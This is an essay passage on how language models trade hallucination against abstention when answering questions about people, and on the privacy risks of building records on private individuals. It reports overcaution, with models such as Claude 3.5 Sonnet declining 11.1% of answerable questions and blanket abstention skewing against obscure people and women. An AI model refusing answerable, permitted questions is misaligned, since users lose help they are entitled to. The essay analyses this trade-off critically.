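A model that abstains on everything would score zero at every target, beating both OpenAI models in the SimpleQA example, but nobody would use it. Less extreme caution also leaves answerable questions unanswered. In the test by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the fewest wrong answers when the text was sufficient (3.2%), but it also abstained on 11.1% of those questions. GPT-4o abstained on 4.8% and was wrong on 12.7%. Nguyen and colleagues found the same trade-off when they strengthened the parts of models that promote abstention.

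A model that uses one confidence threshold for everybody will answer most questions about famous people and decline many about obscure ones, who are the people retrieval is supposed to help. Wikipedia's articles about women are shorter on average, so a system that abstains when the record is thin would probably also decline questions about women more often than questions about men.

A system can avoid much of this loss by deciding fact by fact what to include. Haque and colleagues' system replaces its whole answer with an apology, even if the pages supported some of its claims. A more useful reply would be that Halina Rudek was a painter from Kraków and that the record has no birth date. Kalai and colleagues mention leaving out doubtful details and asking the user a question as alternatives to a bare "I don't know". A question is particularly useful when the user may mean a namesake who has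 no record.

### The privacy objection

Recording more people could also reduce abstentions. Adding a singer who died in 1890 raises few objections, but a larger database would expose living private individuals to risks that most of them never agreed to.

Accuracy wouldn't remove these risks. Copilot gave out the journalist Martin Bernklau's address and telephone number, and a system with better records would do that more reliably. Harmless facts can also become dangerous when a database puts someone's employer, home town and relatives in one place, because a stalker or fraudster no longer has to search for each one.

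Adding details from memoirs to records can expose people other than the author. A memoir may describe a former spouse or a neighbour who never chose to appear in it, and a structured record would make that description, along with any mistakes, much easier to find than a page in an old book. European data protection law gives people the right to have false data about them corrected, but they first have to find the entry and then track down every copy.

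The strongest reason to keep records on private people is that models already invent things about them. A short, accurate record might replace a false story, and some people would surely want one. The database's operators could ask for their consent and let them choose which facts to include. For everyone else, a model that declines to answer gives much of the same protection without the database. For example, ChatGPT did not need a record of Arve Hjalmar Holmen to reply that it didn't know who he was.
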